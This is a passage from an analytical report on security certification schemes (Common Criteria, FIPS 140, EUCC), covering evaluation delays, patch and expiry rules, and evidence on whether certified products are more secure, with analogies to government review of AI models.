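The June order limits the government's access to 30 days, which complicates the comparison. When the CMVP is overloaded, vendors wait, and anyone can see the queue on NIST's list. An AI review team with too many models would have to examine each one less thoroughly or ask developers for more time. Without a public list of reviews, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either was happening.

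### Products that change faster than their evaluations

Some delays come from the length of the evaluation itself, not from a queue. Orange Book evaluations took two to three years, so vendors could replace a product before its rating arrived. Microsoft launched Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, and it received its Orange Book rating in late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Windows 2000 got its Common Criteria certificate in October 2002, a year after Windows XP came out.

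The GAO's 2006 audit of the American scheme found that Common Criteria evaluations took from several months at the lower levels to as long as two years at EAL4, and could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. These delays partly explain the auditors' complaint that evaluated products often didn't match what agencies needed, since a certificate for an older firewall doesn't cover this year's model. Patel's more recent figures are much the same, which suggests that the change to published tests has not made evaluations much faster or less expensive.

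Encryption modules have the same problem. ABI Research estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation can easily cost more than $200,000 in fees, laboratory charges and consultancy, and take 18 to 30 months from start to finish. The shorter government queue should shorten that time, but the laboratory and vendor work remains. In December 2026 the under-test list still included two encryption components of Windows 11 version 23H2, which Microsoft had released in autumn 2023. Apple's modules for its OS 26 software were in review or coordination, and those for OS 27 had already gone to the laboratory in October.

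The wait also affects customers. When a cloud vendor depends on an old module whose replacement is still in the queue, FedRAMP gives the vendor three options. It can switch to another module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old one, or adopt the new one before the CMVP approves it. If it keeps the old module or adopts the new one early, it must record an open vulnerability. The newer module may well be safer, but the vendor gets no credit for that, and FedRAMP declines to advise on the choice.

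### What faster reviews give up

Algorithm testing is the most automated stage, since every test has a right answer and a NIST server can check the results. Geomys's algorithm certificate for its new module has 3,366 rows, too many to check by hand. However, ABI Research estimates that this stage takes 12 to 18 months and costs $100,000 or more, even though NIST charges nothing for the test. Most of that time and money goes to preparation, consultants and laboratory work, which a faster server wouldn't reduce.

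NIST is now trying to automate more of the module review. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing process as "heavily manual" and out of step with the industry. The team's trial system checks each submission against a set of rules and immediately reports inconsistencies, which the laboratory has to correct before the system will accept the package. It also selects the evidence that applies to each kind of module, so a laboratory testing a software library needn't deal with requirements for chips. The team began with software modules and has identified the kinds of evidence that people will still have to judge. Celi and colleagues released a draft guide in April 2026.

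The rules can catch a missing document or two contradictory answers, but not a laboratory that stopped testing too early and filled in every field correctly. If automation frees reviewers from clerical checks, they will have more time to look for incomplete testing, but an agency under pressure could just as easily use the time to issue more certificates. The project also supports an arrangement in which accredited organisations test their own products and report directly to NIST. That would remove much of the waiting, but also the independence that an outside laboratory is supposed to provide.

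Fees are meant to cover some of the programme's costs, and in principle they let it grow as submissions do. Lawlor describes a growing programme with shrinking resources, which suggests that this hasn't happened, perhaps because fee income doesn't automatically bring permission to hire. Fees also cause delays. French and Cawthra explain that NIST can't assign a report to a reviewer until the fee has arrived, so the programme began letting laboratories request the invoice while they were still finishing the report. The fee is a small burden for Apple but a larger one for a start-up with a single product, which already has to pay the laboratory.

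Deadlines are easy to announce, but they work only if missing them has consequences. According to atsec, the CMVP promised in 2024 to respond within seven days during coordination. On 30 November 2026, 12 of the 19 modules waiting for the CMVP's response had been waiting longer than that, five of them since September. The promise may have lapsed by then; if not, the staff were evidently too busy to keep it. The 18-month cap on test listings also seems to have lapsed or gone unenforced. When a deadline passes, an agency short of reviewers has to choose between approving a product it hasn't finished examining and punishing a vendor for the agency's own delay.

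France and Germany limited the time spent on the evaluation itself. The French scheme, CSPN, which started in 2008, gives the laboratory about 25 person-days, plus ten if the product relies on cryptography, and the work is expected to take around eight weeks. Germany introduced a similar scheme, BSZ, in 2021, and the two countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates. The evaluators spend less time on design documents than in a Common Criteria evaluation and more on trying to break the product. When the time runs out, they report what they have found.

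In a fixed-time evaluation, the vendor knows the price and the end date in advance, and a laboratory can't win its business by promising to stop sooner. Evaluators can also plan their work, because poor documents don't stretch a two-month evaluation to two years. However, the time limit makes the evaluation less thorough. A product that takes two months of study to break can pass, and a complicated product is examined less thoroughly than a simple one unless the scheme allows more time for it. The Common Criteria recognition arrangement doesn't cover these certificates, so a vendor that sells in the United States or Japan still needs the longer Common Criteria evaluation.

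The June order's 30-day limit applies to calendar time and, unlike a fixed-time evaluation, not to effort. Two testers can put about 40 working days into a model in that time, and 20 testers can put in about 400. Under the French scheme, a buyer at least knows how much work went into each certificate. A developer or member of the public who hears that the government had a model for 30 days learns very little about how much work the testers did.

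## What happens when the product changes or the certificate expires

Even a thorough review applies only to the version that the reviewers examined. When the vendor of a certified firewall releases a security patch, the agency running it can install the patch, which takes the firewall outside the certificate, or keep the certified version with its flaw. Delaying the patch is risky because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the vendor fixed. According to Patel, certificate "maintenance moves at scheme speed while patches move at exploit speed", so customers are split between the two choices.

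A firewall can also drift out of its evaluated configuration without being patched. Patel's examples are an administrator who turns on an old cipher suite for one outdated client, and a troubleshooting setting that nobody switches back. Each decision is reasonable, and the firewall gives no warning. Governments rely on certificates when they buy products, but nobody is responsible for checking later whether the certificate still applies.

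### How a patch gets certified

The Common Criteria procedure for changed products is called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an Impact Analysis Report, which explains what changed and how the change affects security. If the change is minor, the scheme adds a maintenance update to the existing certificate without a new evaluation. A major change needs a re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier work. Urgency doesn't affect how a patch is classified, so a large fix for a dangerous flaw still has to go through the slower re-evaluation.

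The CMVP has a similar system for encryption modules. The laboratory tests what changed and submits a report, and the CMVP assigns the report to a scenario. Under FIPS 140-2, scenario 3A was a shortened route for fixing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In 2022, NIST listed it among the updates that leave a module's expiry date unchanged. A vendor that patched its module in the fourth year therefore paid the laboratory again for a certificate with about a year left. Keeping the old date is defensible because the laboratory hadn't re-examined the whole module, but it gave vendors little reason to certify patches late in a module's life.

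FedRAMP is more flexible with cloud providers. Under a policy on cryptographic modules adopted in January 2025, it prefers a patched module to a validated one with a known flaw. A provider can follow a validated module's "update stream", the later versions in which the vendor fixes problems, and install each fix when it comes out. But a provider that adopts a new FIPS 140-3 module before the CMVP approves it must still record an open vulnerability.

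The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, tries to settle the question before the patch exists. Under the regulation that the European Commission adopted in January 2024, a vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. The laboratory checks how the vendor develops and releases patches and whether the product's update mechanism works. The vendor can then issue patches under that procedure, and has five working days to take a further step that depends on the patch:

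- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part of the product, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If the patch makes a minor change of a kind that the certification anticipated, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for review, and the certification body can issue a new version of the certificate.
- If the patch fixes a critical vulnerability, the laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, but the vendor can distribute the patch in the meantime.

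The rule for critical vulnerabilities matters most because delays in patching them do the most harm. It helps only vendors whose patching procedure was evaluated at the start, and it relies on them to classify their own patches honestly. A large change that fixes a less serious flaw still goes through the ordinary process.

### What vendors wrote in 25 maintenance updates

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, examined how vendors had used assurance continuity. They collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the products to known vulnerabilities. They found 25 maintenance updates that followed a vulnerability in an already certified product, and read each one by hand.

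All 25 updates contained some analysis of vulnerabilities. In one, the vendor fixed three CVEs three years after certification, though all three were public before the product was certified. In another, the vendor only revised the guidance document to make sure that a vulnerable feature, off by default, stayed off. The flawed code apparently remained in the product, so customers depended on an administrator following the manual.

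In several other updates, the vendor argued that the vulnerability lay outside the evaluated part of the product. This argument can be sound, since a flaw in a web interface that the laboratory never examined doesn't contradict the laboratory's findings. But the vendors gave their reasoning in the Impact Analysis Reports, which aren't published. A customer who uses that web interface learns that the certificate still stands, but can't find out whether the product is safe to use.

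In a later study, *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues also found that some vendors responded to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing the certified scope instead of fixing the flaw and recertifying the product. The researchers accept that this is sometimes justified, for example when a component can't be updated.

The 25 updates show what can go wrong but not how often, because the study doesn't report how many fell into each group. The study also left out smartcards, whose makers rarely use the CVE catalogue. The software had matched 362 certificates to at least one vulnerability, so few vendors seem to have used maintenance updates to deal with vulnerabilities. Some of the others may have recertified instead, and some of the flaws came to light only after the certificate had expired.

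Schemes also rarely seem to withdraw a certificate because of a publicly known flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn early. Only two of those products had a known CVE.

### What an expired certificate still allows

A certificate's five-year term ends on a fixed date. For example, NIST certified a module for the Go programming language in November 2026, and that certificate moves to the historical list after 12 November 2031.

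Agencies can keep historical modules in their existing systems and, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, can buy more copies for those systems. But they must stop using any module whose certificate the CMVP has revoked.

Expiry dates make sense because attackers learn new methods after the laboratory has finished testing. But the date is a poor guide to whether a particular product is still secure. A sound module moves to the historical list on the same schedule as a weak one, and a module with a newly discovered flaw can stay on the active list for years.

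### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026 all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates stopped being active, regardless of when the CMVP had issued them. A module certified in early 2023 therefore had an active certificate for about three and a half years instead of five. NIST had announced the date by September 2020, which gave vendors and agencies six years' notice, but they had less time in practice because the first FIPS 140-3 certificates didn't appear until 2022.

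The number of certificates that moved is uncertain. NIST's website gave "over 1,000" active modules across both versions in April, and FedRAMP counted 614 completed FIPS 140-3 certifications in July. The difference suggests that roughly 400 FIPS 140-2 certificates were still active in the summer. This estimate is rough, partly because NIST doesn't seem to update its figure often. The website still gave "over 1,000" on 20 November, two months after the FIPS 140-2 modules were due to leave the active list. That can hardly have been right, since *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports only 854 public FIPS 140-3 records in December.

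If new certificates arrived steadily between July and December, about 700 FIPS 140-3 certificates existed on the day of the change. That was more than the 400 old modules, but a vendor that needs a software library cannot use a certificate for a disk drive. NIST still had 182 modules in process on 24 November, including some from Cisco, Google and Red Hat. It had warned buyers years earlier that the choice of FIPS 140-3 modules might be limited for several years.

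Because existing systems could keep their modules, agencies didn't have to switch anything off in September. The change was hardest on products still going through some other approval, such as voting systems. Voting system manufacturers had to use active modules, but a module that was active when development began could become historical before testing ended. Replacing it at that stage is slow and expensive.

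The Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) lets manufacturers request an exception for these modules. They must justify the old module in writing at the outset, including the alternatives they considered, and show that its algorithms still meet NIST's standards. The testing laboratory makes a recommendation, and the commission decides each case in coordination with NIST. The exception covers only systems submitted before 1 January 2027.

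The commission's memo also notes that the CMVP no longer accepts updates to FIPS 140-2 modules on the historical list, although it does for FIPS 140-3 modules. If someone finds a flaw in a historical 140-2 module next year, an agency may keep using the flawed version in its existing systems, but the vendor cannot get a repaired version validated. The agency's only certified option is to move to a different module.

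Many vendors avoided the queue by having another organisation's certificate reissued in their own names. In *The Fastest Path to FIPS 140-3 Certificate Ownership*, Archer (2026) warned vendors in May that the deadline was near and offered to reissue SafeLogic's certificate this way. SafeLogic, where Archer runs the compliance programme, says it delivers 75% of all such rebrands. OpenSSL now offers the same service for its own module. A vendor still has to build the new module into its product.

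### Certificates that depend on other certificates

Replacing a module is harder when other certified products are built on it. A smartcard, for example, has a chip, an operating system and an application, often from different companies. In a composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates the chip first, and the next company only has to show that it uses the certified chip correctly. This saves much repeated work, but the new product's certificate depends on the chip's older one.

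In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues used software to trace these links through 5,394 certified products. About 62% of smartcard products used or shared a component with another certified product, compared with 3% of other products. In November 2023 the ten most widely used components, all chips, supported 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. The software misread about one link in ten, too few to change the overall pattern.

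A flaw in one of these chips can reach many products, and it can be hard to find out who is affected. In 2017 researchers reported ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation software that let an attacker work out a private key from the public one. Estonia's identity cards used an affected chip. A memo to all EU members that June named two affected products and the company that had integrated them, but not Infineon, which made the chip. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

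In the earlier *sec-certs* paper, Janovsky and colleagues tried to retrace the links from the memo. The two products led them to two Infineon chip certificates, and those led to more than a hundred others. Estonia's certificate was not among them, because its card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software. Warnings based on this list would have reached many governments but not Estonia's, which had an election coming up.

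To keep the lower layers of a composite product from getting too old, the German and Dutch schemes require a fresh evaluation of its oldest certificate every 18 months. Dutch products broke this rule in 1% of cases and German products in 23%. In France, 19% of products exceeded the same limit, though only 4% of those certified since 2020 did. In Spain, 43% of products complied. Janovsky and colleagues had no clear explanation for the differences, and some schemes may have done reassessments without publishing them.

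Few products rely on components with archived certificates. The software flagged 40, and a manual check reduced that to 14, mostly because the Common Criteria portal listed wrong dates for 17. Six of the 14 used components whose certificates had been archived within the previous year, probably during the evaluation. The other eight were versions of one German network device, the KoCoBox, which relied on a smartcard whose certificate had been archived almost three years before the latest version was certified. The vendor may simply have failed to update the paperwork.

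In a more worrying case, four certificates were archived together after a vulnerability, and their evaluation results were then used to issue new certificates quickly. An electronic passport product certified after that still listed the compromised components on its certificate but left them out of its Security Target. Janovsky and colleagues suggest either that this was a documentation error or that the flaw became public after the evaluation but before the certificate was issued.

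### Whether certification can follow an urgent change

Each of these procedures assumes that the change can wait for some paperwork. That assumption was tested on 2 December 2026, when the NSA urged agencies to move national-security systems to quantum-resistant encryption more quickly. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later.

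Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before publishing, and they did not name the algorithms or release their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027.

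The government had planned a slower move. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out how NIST would replace its older public-key algorithms. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate the two main families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, after 2030. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the GAO audited 24 agencies and found that none had fully adopted the post-quantum practices it looked for.

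An agency that wants to move quickly to the new post-quantum algorithms needs a validated module that includes them. Hurst found that only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Of the 14 that covered signatures, eight were for software, and the CMVP had issued six of those in November. If the companies had made their announcement in October, agencies would have had only two validated software options for post-quantum signatures.

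The process was slow even for OpenSSL, a well-known library. Its developers released both algorithms in April 2025, and the certificate came in November 2026, about 19 months later. Ordinary users had the new algorithms throughout. For many customers, the certificate is also only the first step. Some vendors build a copy of OpenSSL into their own programs, so an agency can't update that copy by updating the library on its computers and has to wait for a new version of the program. If the vendor wants the certificate to cover an operating system that the laboratory didn't test, it has to make another submission to the CMVP.

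The certificates also wouldn't show that anything was wrong, because a module that correctly implements a weakened algorithm stays on the active list unless NIST acts. If an agency adopts an unvalidated post-quantum module instead, its data counts as unprotected under NIST's rule. Hybrid key exchange could ease this problem by combining an old method with a new one, so that the connection stays secure as long as either holds. Ivezic reports that NIST has confirmed a way to validate it under FIPS 140.

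Some validated modules were ready when the news came, so certification did not fail this test completely. But they were ready because NIST had published the new standards in 2024 and a few vendors had started early. A weakness that required an entirely new algorithm, or a fix within weeks, would have forced agencies to choose between secure and compliant encryption. FedRAMP lets providers act first and record the risk, which seems better suited to such an emergency than the ordinary CMVP process.

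AI models will raise the same problem more often, because a developer can retrain a model, change its filters or give it new tools within days of a review. Customers can also fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and even a little of this training can weaken its safeguards. The size of a change is therefore a poor test of whether the model needs another review, and reviewers would do better to rerun a fixed set of tests on dangerous abilities and safeguards after each update. As under EUCC's rule for critical patches, a developer that finds a serious flaw in a safeguard should be able to release the fix at once and have it checked afterwards. If a developer claims that a change is too minor to review, the reviewers should publish the reasons, which Common Criteria schemes don't do. These measures help little with open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune without telling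 the reviewers. The most reviewers can do is fine-tune such a model themselves before its release to see how easily the safeguards can be removed.

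## Whether certified products are more secure

Governments accept long evaluations and outdated certificates because they expect certified products to be more secure. In the largest attempt to check this, Janovsky and colleagues compared 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's annotated collection of CVEs.

### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

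The certificates and the database name products differently. The database lists the vendor, name and version of affected products in separate fields, while the Common Criteria portal gives the manufacturer and a free-form title, so the researchers' software had to extract the version from the title. It then looked for product records from the same vendor with a matching version number. The matching was loose enough that a product certified as version 5.1.2 could match a record for version 5.1. The software scored how closely the names agreed, and if the score was above a set threshold, it assumed that the certified product had every vulnerability listed for that record. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates by hand and judged 89% of the matches correct.

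The 89% is the matching's precision, the share of matches that were right. It doesn't show how many true matches the software missed. The team required a high score to avoid false matches, which meant missing more true ones, and calls its results a lower bound. The software found a product record for only 684 certificates, 13% of the total.

The software found known vulnerabilities for 88 of the 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones (7%). These percentages are probably too low, because it couldn't find vulnerabilities for the 87% of certificates it couldn't match to a database record. Of the 684 it did match, 362 (53%) had at least one known vulnerability. That figure is probably too high, because many products get a record in the database only after someone reports a flaw in them. The real share could be almost anywhere between 7% and 53%.

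About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date, so the laboratory couldn't have looked them up. The other 41% were already public, but the laboratories didn't necessarily overlook them. Řezník and Švenda give other possible explanations in *A data-driven approach for analyzing Common Criteria and FIPS 140 security certificates*. The vendor may already have fixed the flaw, the evaluated configuration may block it, or it may affect only hardware that the certified product doesn't use. Řezník manages government certifications at the software company Red Hat, and Švenda belongs to the sec-certs team. They add that NIAP requires a vulnerability search no more than 30 days old, which can force vendors to change a product at the last minute.

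The software counted 3,114 vulnerabilities across the 362 products. The most common kind was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the space set aside for it. Faulty input checking came second. Janovsky and colleagues found much the same mix as an earlier study had found in open-source software.

They also tested whether products that had undergone more demanding evaluations had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid, and they measured severity by the average score on the standard 0 to 10 scale. The table shows some of the correlations between rankings. A value of −1 would mean that a higher evaluation level always went with fewer or milder vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no relationship.

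| What the level grades | Correlation with number of CVEs | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole evaluation (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Configuration management | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The EAL is almost unrelated to the number of vulnerabilities, and the correlation of −0.02 could easily be due to chance. Its correlation with severity, −0.28, is unlikely to be due to chance but is modest. Squaring it shows that differences in level account for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. The researchers call associations of this size strong, which overstates them.

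The table also gives a reason to doubt that the evaluations themselves caused the lower severity. Configuration management covers how a vendor keeps track of versions and files, while vulnerability assessment has evaluators try to break the product, yet the two correlate about equally with milder vulnerabilities. Since a higher EAL raises most of these requirements together, each correlation may simply reflect the whole package, or the kind of product for which vendors seek a high level. Flaw remediation, the vendor's procedure for handling reported flaws, isn't part of any EAL, and its correlations were slightly positive, perhaps because vendors with a good procedure publish more CVEs.

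### Why the figures don't show an effect

The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it cannot show whether certification makes firewalls safer. Even if researchers compared certified firewalls with similar uncertified ones, the two groups would differ in other ways. Certified products tend to come from large vendors with government customers, and widely used products attract more researchers, who find more flaws. A product may have no CVEs because it is secure or because nobody has looked for flaws.

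Red Hat's releases show how hard a fair comparison would be. According to Řezník and Švenda, the company keeps its Common Criteria certificates up to date for releases with extended support, but not for those it supports for only six months. The same company builds both kinds of release, which would help a comparison, but if an evaluator finds a flaw in one release, Red Hat can fix it in all of them. The uncertified releases would then improve too, and the comparison could show no benefit even if the evaluation had done a lot of good.

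The vulnerability database also can't show the most direct benefit of testing, because a flaw that a laboratory finds and the vendor fixes before the product goes on sale normally doesn't get a CVE.

Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of most of the analysis because the CVE catalogue covers them poorly. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities among all the certified smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. The exclusion removed the largest category of certified products, which also had the most high-level certificates.

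For other products, the software treated every part as evaluated. A vulnerability in a component excluded from the evaluation therefore counts against the certificate, which is unfair to the laboratory but closer to what buyers expect. The certification report for one network camera included the assumption that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". If someone later found a flaw in the camera's network interface, the evaluators would not have missed anything they were asked to test, but the customer would still have an insecure camera.

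### Failures in highly certified products

The best-documented failures come from cryptographic chips and modules, some of which specialist laboratories had examined at high certification levels. Because these are selected cases, they show the kinds of flaw that certified products have had, but not how often certification fails.

ROCA, the flaw that affected Estonia's identity cards, came from a shortcut in Infineon's key generation software. An RSA key is safe only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers behind it. To find primes quickly, the software built each one from this formula:

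p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is the product of the first several dozen primes or more (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), and the software chose k and a at random. The formula ensures that no small prime divides p, which saves time. But in a 2,048-bit key, M accounts for most of each prime's length, so k and a supply only about 300 bits of randomness instead of the roughly 1,000 a prime that size should have. An attacker could use this structure to recover the primes from the public key. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimates that this would take at most 17 days and $40,300 of rented computing for a 2,048-bit key, and 45 minutes and $76 for a 1,024-bit key.

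CRoCS's *ROCA*, from the university laboratory that found the flaw and later built sec-certs, dates the flaw to at least 2012 and notes that affected devices had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates. RSA's *ROCA* (2017), a commentary from the security company, argues that the evaluation concerned whether the chip implemented its functions securely, not whether the "fast prime" method was itself secure. Patel points out that some of these evaluations did claim resistance to highly capable attackers, and that new cryptanalysis defeated the chips anyway. Finding the full attack took original mathematics, which is a lot to ask of an evaluation laboratory on a deadline. However, the method left a recognisable pattern in every public key, so an evaluator who had generated a large batch of keys and looked for patterns might have noticed a problem.

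Minerva and TPM-Fail, both from 2019, describe attacks on ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and an attacker who learns enough about many of these numbers can calculate the private key. On the affected chips, signing was slightly faster when the secret number was short, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could pick out those made with short numbers. About one signature in 256 uses a number that is at least one byte short.

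The Minerva vulnerability probably arose from the way one certified product used another. Athena's IDProtect smartcard used an Atmel cryptographic library with two sets of functions, one called secure and one called fast. The library's Security Target stated that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the card probably used the fast functions by mistake. The library's documentation was accurate, but the card's composite evaluation should have caught the error.

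The TPM-Fail vulnerabilities affected trusted platform modules, the security chips in many computers. One affected chip, made by STMicroelectronics, had both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. The researchers who found the flaws also attacked a firmware version of such a module over a noisy network. The Hacker News (2019) quotes them as saying they recovered a server's private key by timing 45,000 login handshakes. They concluded that the industry needed to reassess remote attacks, since one of the chips they had broken was certified as secure against this type of leak.

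In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a similar leak in another Infineon library. One step of the signature, a modular inversion, took an amount of time that depended on the secret number. An attacker with physical access could open a device such as a YubiKey login token, record its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes and later calculate the key. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. Re-evaluations can reuse earlier work, so these were probably far fewer than 80 independent searches. The laboratories' detailed reports on the products affected by EUCLEAK and TPM-Fail aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators measured the timing and misjudged it or never measured it.

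The flaw in Taiwan's identity cards was so rare that a small sample would probably not have revealed it. In 2013 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues reported that they had broken 184 of more than two million keys from the country's Citizen Digital Certificate database. Government-issued smartcards had generated the keys, and the cards' advertising cited a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificate. Of the 184 keys, 103 shared a prime factor with another key, which makes both easy to break. The method that quickly finds the common factor 7 in 77 and 91 also works on numbers hundreds of digits long. The team used patterns in the shared primes to break the other 81 keys.

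The cards' hardware generator sometimes produced poor random numbers, and the software neither rejected them reliably nor mixed them well enough to hide the fault. Only about one key in 11,000 was breakable. If the faults were spread evenly, a laboratory that generated 1,000 keys would have had roughly a 9% chance of producing at least one breakable key, and would still have had to recognise it.

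The next failure was visible in the certification documents. In 2017 Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger published an attack called DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". It exploited a random number generator that FIPS 140 had long approved and that needed a secret key. Neither FIPS 140-2 nor NIST's 2005 description of the generator specified how vendors should create that key. The researchers read the public certification documents for hundreds of validated products and found 12 whose vendors had written a fixed key into the code. Anyone who extracted the key from one copy could attack the others. The attack took seconds against older Fortinet VPN gateways. These products passed because the laboratories had no requirement on which to fail them.

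With Dual EC, the approved method itself was suspect. Dual EC is a random number generator that the NSA helped to design and NIST approved in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. From its secret state s, it calculates an output from s × Q and its next state from s × P. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knows a number e for which P = e × Q can predict the generator's later outputs. The generator drops only a few bits from each output, so they can recover s × Q with a little guessing. They can then multiply it by e to get s × P, which gives them the next state. Nobody can practically work out e from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the points could have chosen e first and calculated P from it. Outsiders had no way to know whether the NSA had done so.

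Validation would have increased the risk from Dual EC. NIST's standard let users generate their own points, but Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation said in 2013 that a vendor who wanted FIPS 140-2 validation had to use the suspect ones. NIST advised against using Dual EC that September, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and later removed it from the standard. OpenSSL's developers then discovered that a bug had stopped Dual EC from working in their own validated module. The module had passed the algorithm tests, and evidently nobody had used Dual EC in it since. In 2015 Juniper Networks announced that somebody had put unauthorised code into its firewall software. Researchers found that the code had replaced Juniper's Dual EC point with another, which could have let the intruder decrypt customers' VPN traffic.

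### What testing caught

The best evidence that certification helps comes from the CMVP's own records. Its director, Annabelle Lee, reported at a 2002 conference that 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Of 332 algorithm implementations, 88 had security flaws. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports that almost all the evaluated products also had errors in their documentation.

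The share of flawed modules was higher nine years later. NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, a 2011 handout based on quarterly statistics from the laboratories, states that 61% of modules had security flaws that vendors corrected during testing. NIST concluded that, without the programme, federal buyers would more likely than not have ended up with faulty cryptography.

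That conclusion assumes that vendors would have sold the modules as they submitted them. Some would probably have found the faults themselves, and some may have relied on the laboratory to do it. The handout also doesn't separate dangerous flaws from minor departures from the standard. But even if only a fraction of the flaws were dangerous, vendors were submitting modules they believed were ready but weren't. This is direct evidence that testing improved some products, and we can't get such evidence from the vulnerability database.

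The evidence for the Common Criteria is similar, but there is less of it. In GAO's 2006 interviews, NIAP officials said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. All four vendors that GAO asked about this said evaluation had revealed flaws or vulnerabilities in their products or documentation. One laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed products, which could benefit later products too.

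However, a vendor could also respond to a flaw by removing the affected feature from the evaluation, which left the flaw in the product. Exact conformance has since made this harder, though only for features that the Protection Profile covers. GAO also couldn't check the officials' figures because NIAP had never collected data on flaws and fixes, which NIAP blamed on nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors.

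Smartcard evaluations are much more demanding than the search of public sources that a firewall gets. In Europe, chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies maintain a shared list of attacks through a standing working group. Evaluators shine lasers at chips to cause errors and measure their power use to look for secrets. They give each successful attack points for the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and number of samples it took. To pass the highest level of vulnerability analysis, a chip must have no known attack that scores below 31 points. The list grows as researchers discover new attacks, so a chip evaluated this year has to withstand attacks that were unknown ten years ago.

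Certified chips do seem hard to break. Before researchers extracted a key from Google's Titan login token in 2021, they looked for a smartcard that ran the same cryptographic code and was easier to control, explaining that a well-protected commercial chip is usually very hard to attack without inside knowledge. But chip makers also sell to banks and governments, which would presumably demand strong protection even without certificates, so evaluation may not be the only reason the chips are hard to break. Public certification reports also helped the researchers find a suitable card, which shows that publishing them is useful to people looking for flaws.

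A newer study, *DROIDCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough comparison between certified chips and the alternatives. Between March and May 2024, Google tested the part of Android that stores keys on about 600 million devices, for at most a second at a time, and collected 1.5 trillion samples. Some phones keep keys in StrongBox, a dedicated security processor with Common Criteria certification, which may sit on its own chip or share one with the main processor. Others use a protected area of the main processor or ordinary software.

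StrongBox did well in the tests of randomness. The chipsets with the most failures all used the protected area or software, and they included several from MediaTek that repeatedly produced weak random numbers. The timing results were also encouraging. Of the 17 chipset entries with the most devices that appeared to leak, two used StrongBox. In those two, fewer than 1% of the devices tested appeared to leak, compared with 3% to 22% in the other 15.

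The test for weak keys gave the opposite result. Among 505 million RSA keys, the researchers found 94 weak ones, and 86 of these came from StrongBox on phones with Google's Tensor chip and outdated firmware. Most of the bits in these keys' secret primes were zero. Google had already fixed the fault, but those phones hadn't received the fix. StrongBox on seven chipsets from Google and Qualcomm also seemed unable to import one common type of key. That is a failure of reliability more than security, but it could push app developers towards less protected storage.

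The comparison isn't controlled. StrongBox was present in 8.7% of premium phones and 0.2% of cheap ones, so some of its advantage may come from newer and more expensive hardware. The timing entries are only the worst cases, and the method detects only some kinds of leak. Still, the study measured how products behaved in actual use, which a certificate or a list of CVEs can't show. The certified chips look better on most security measures, but they account for nearly all the weak keys.

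### What governments have concluded

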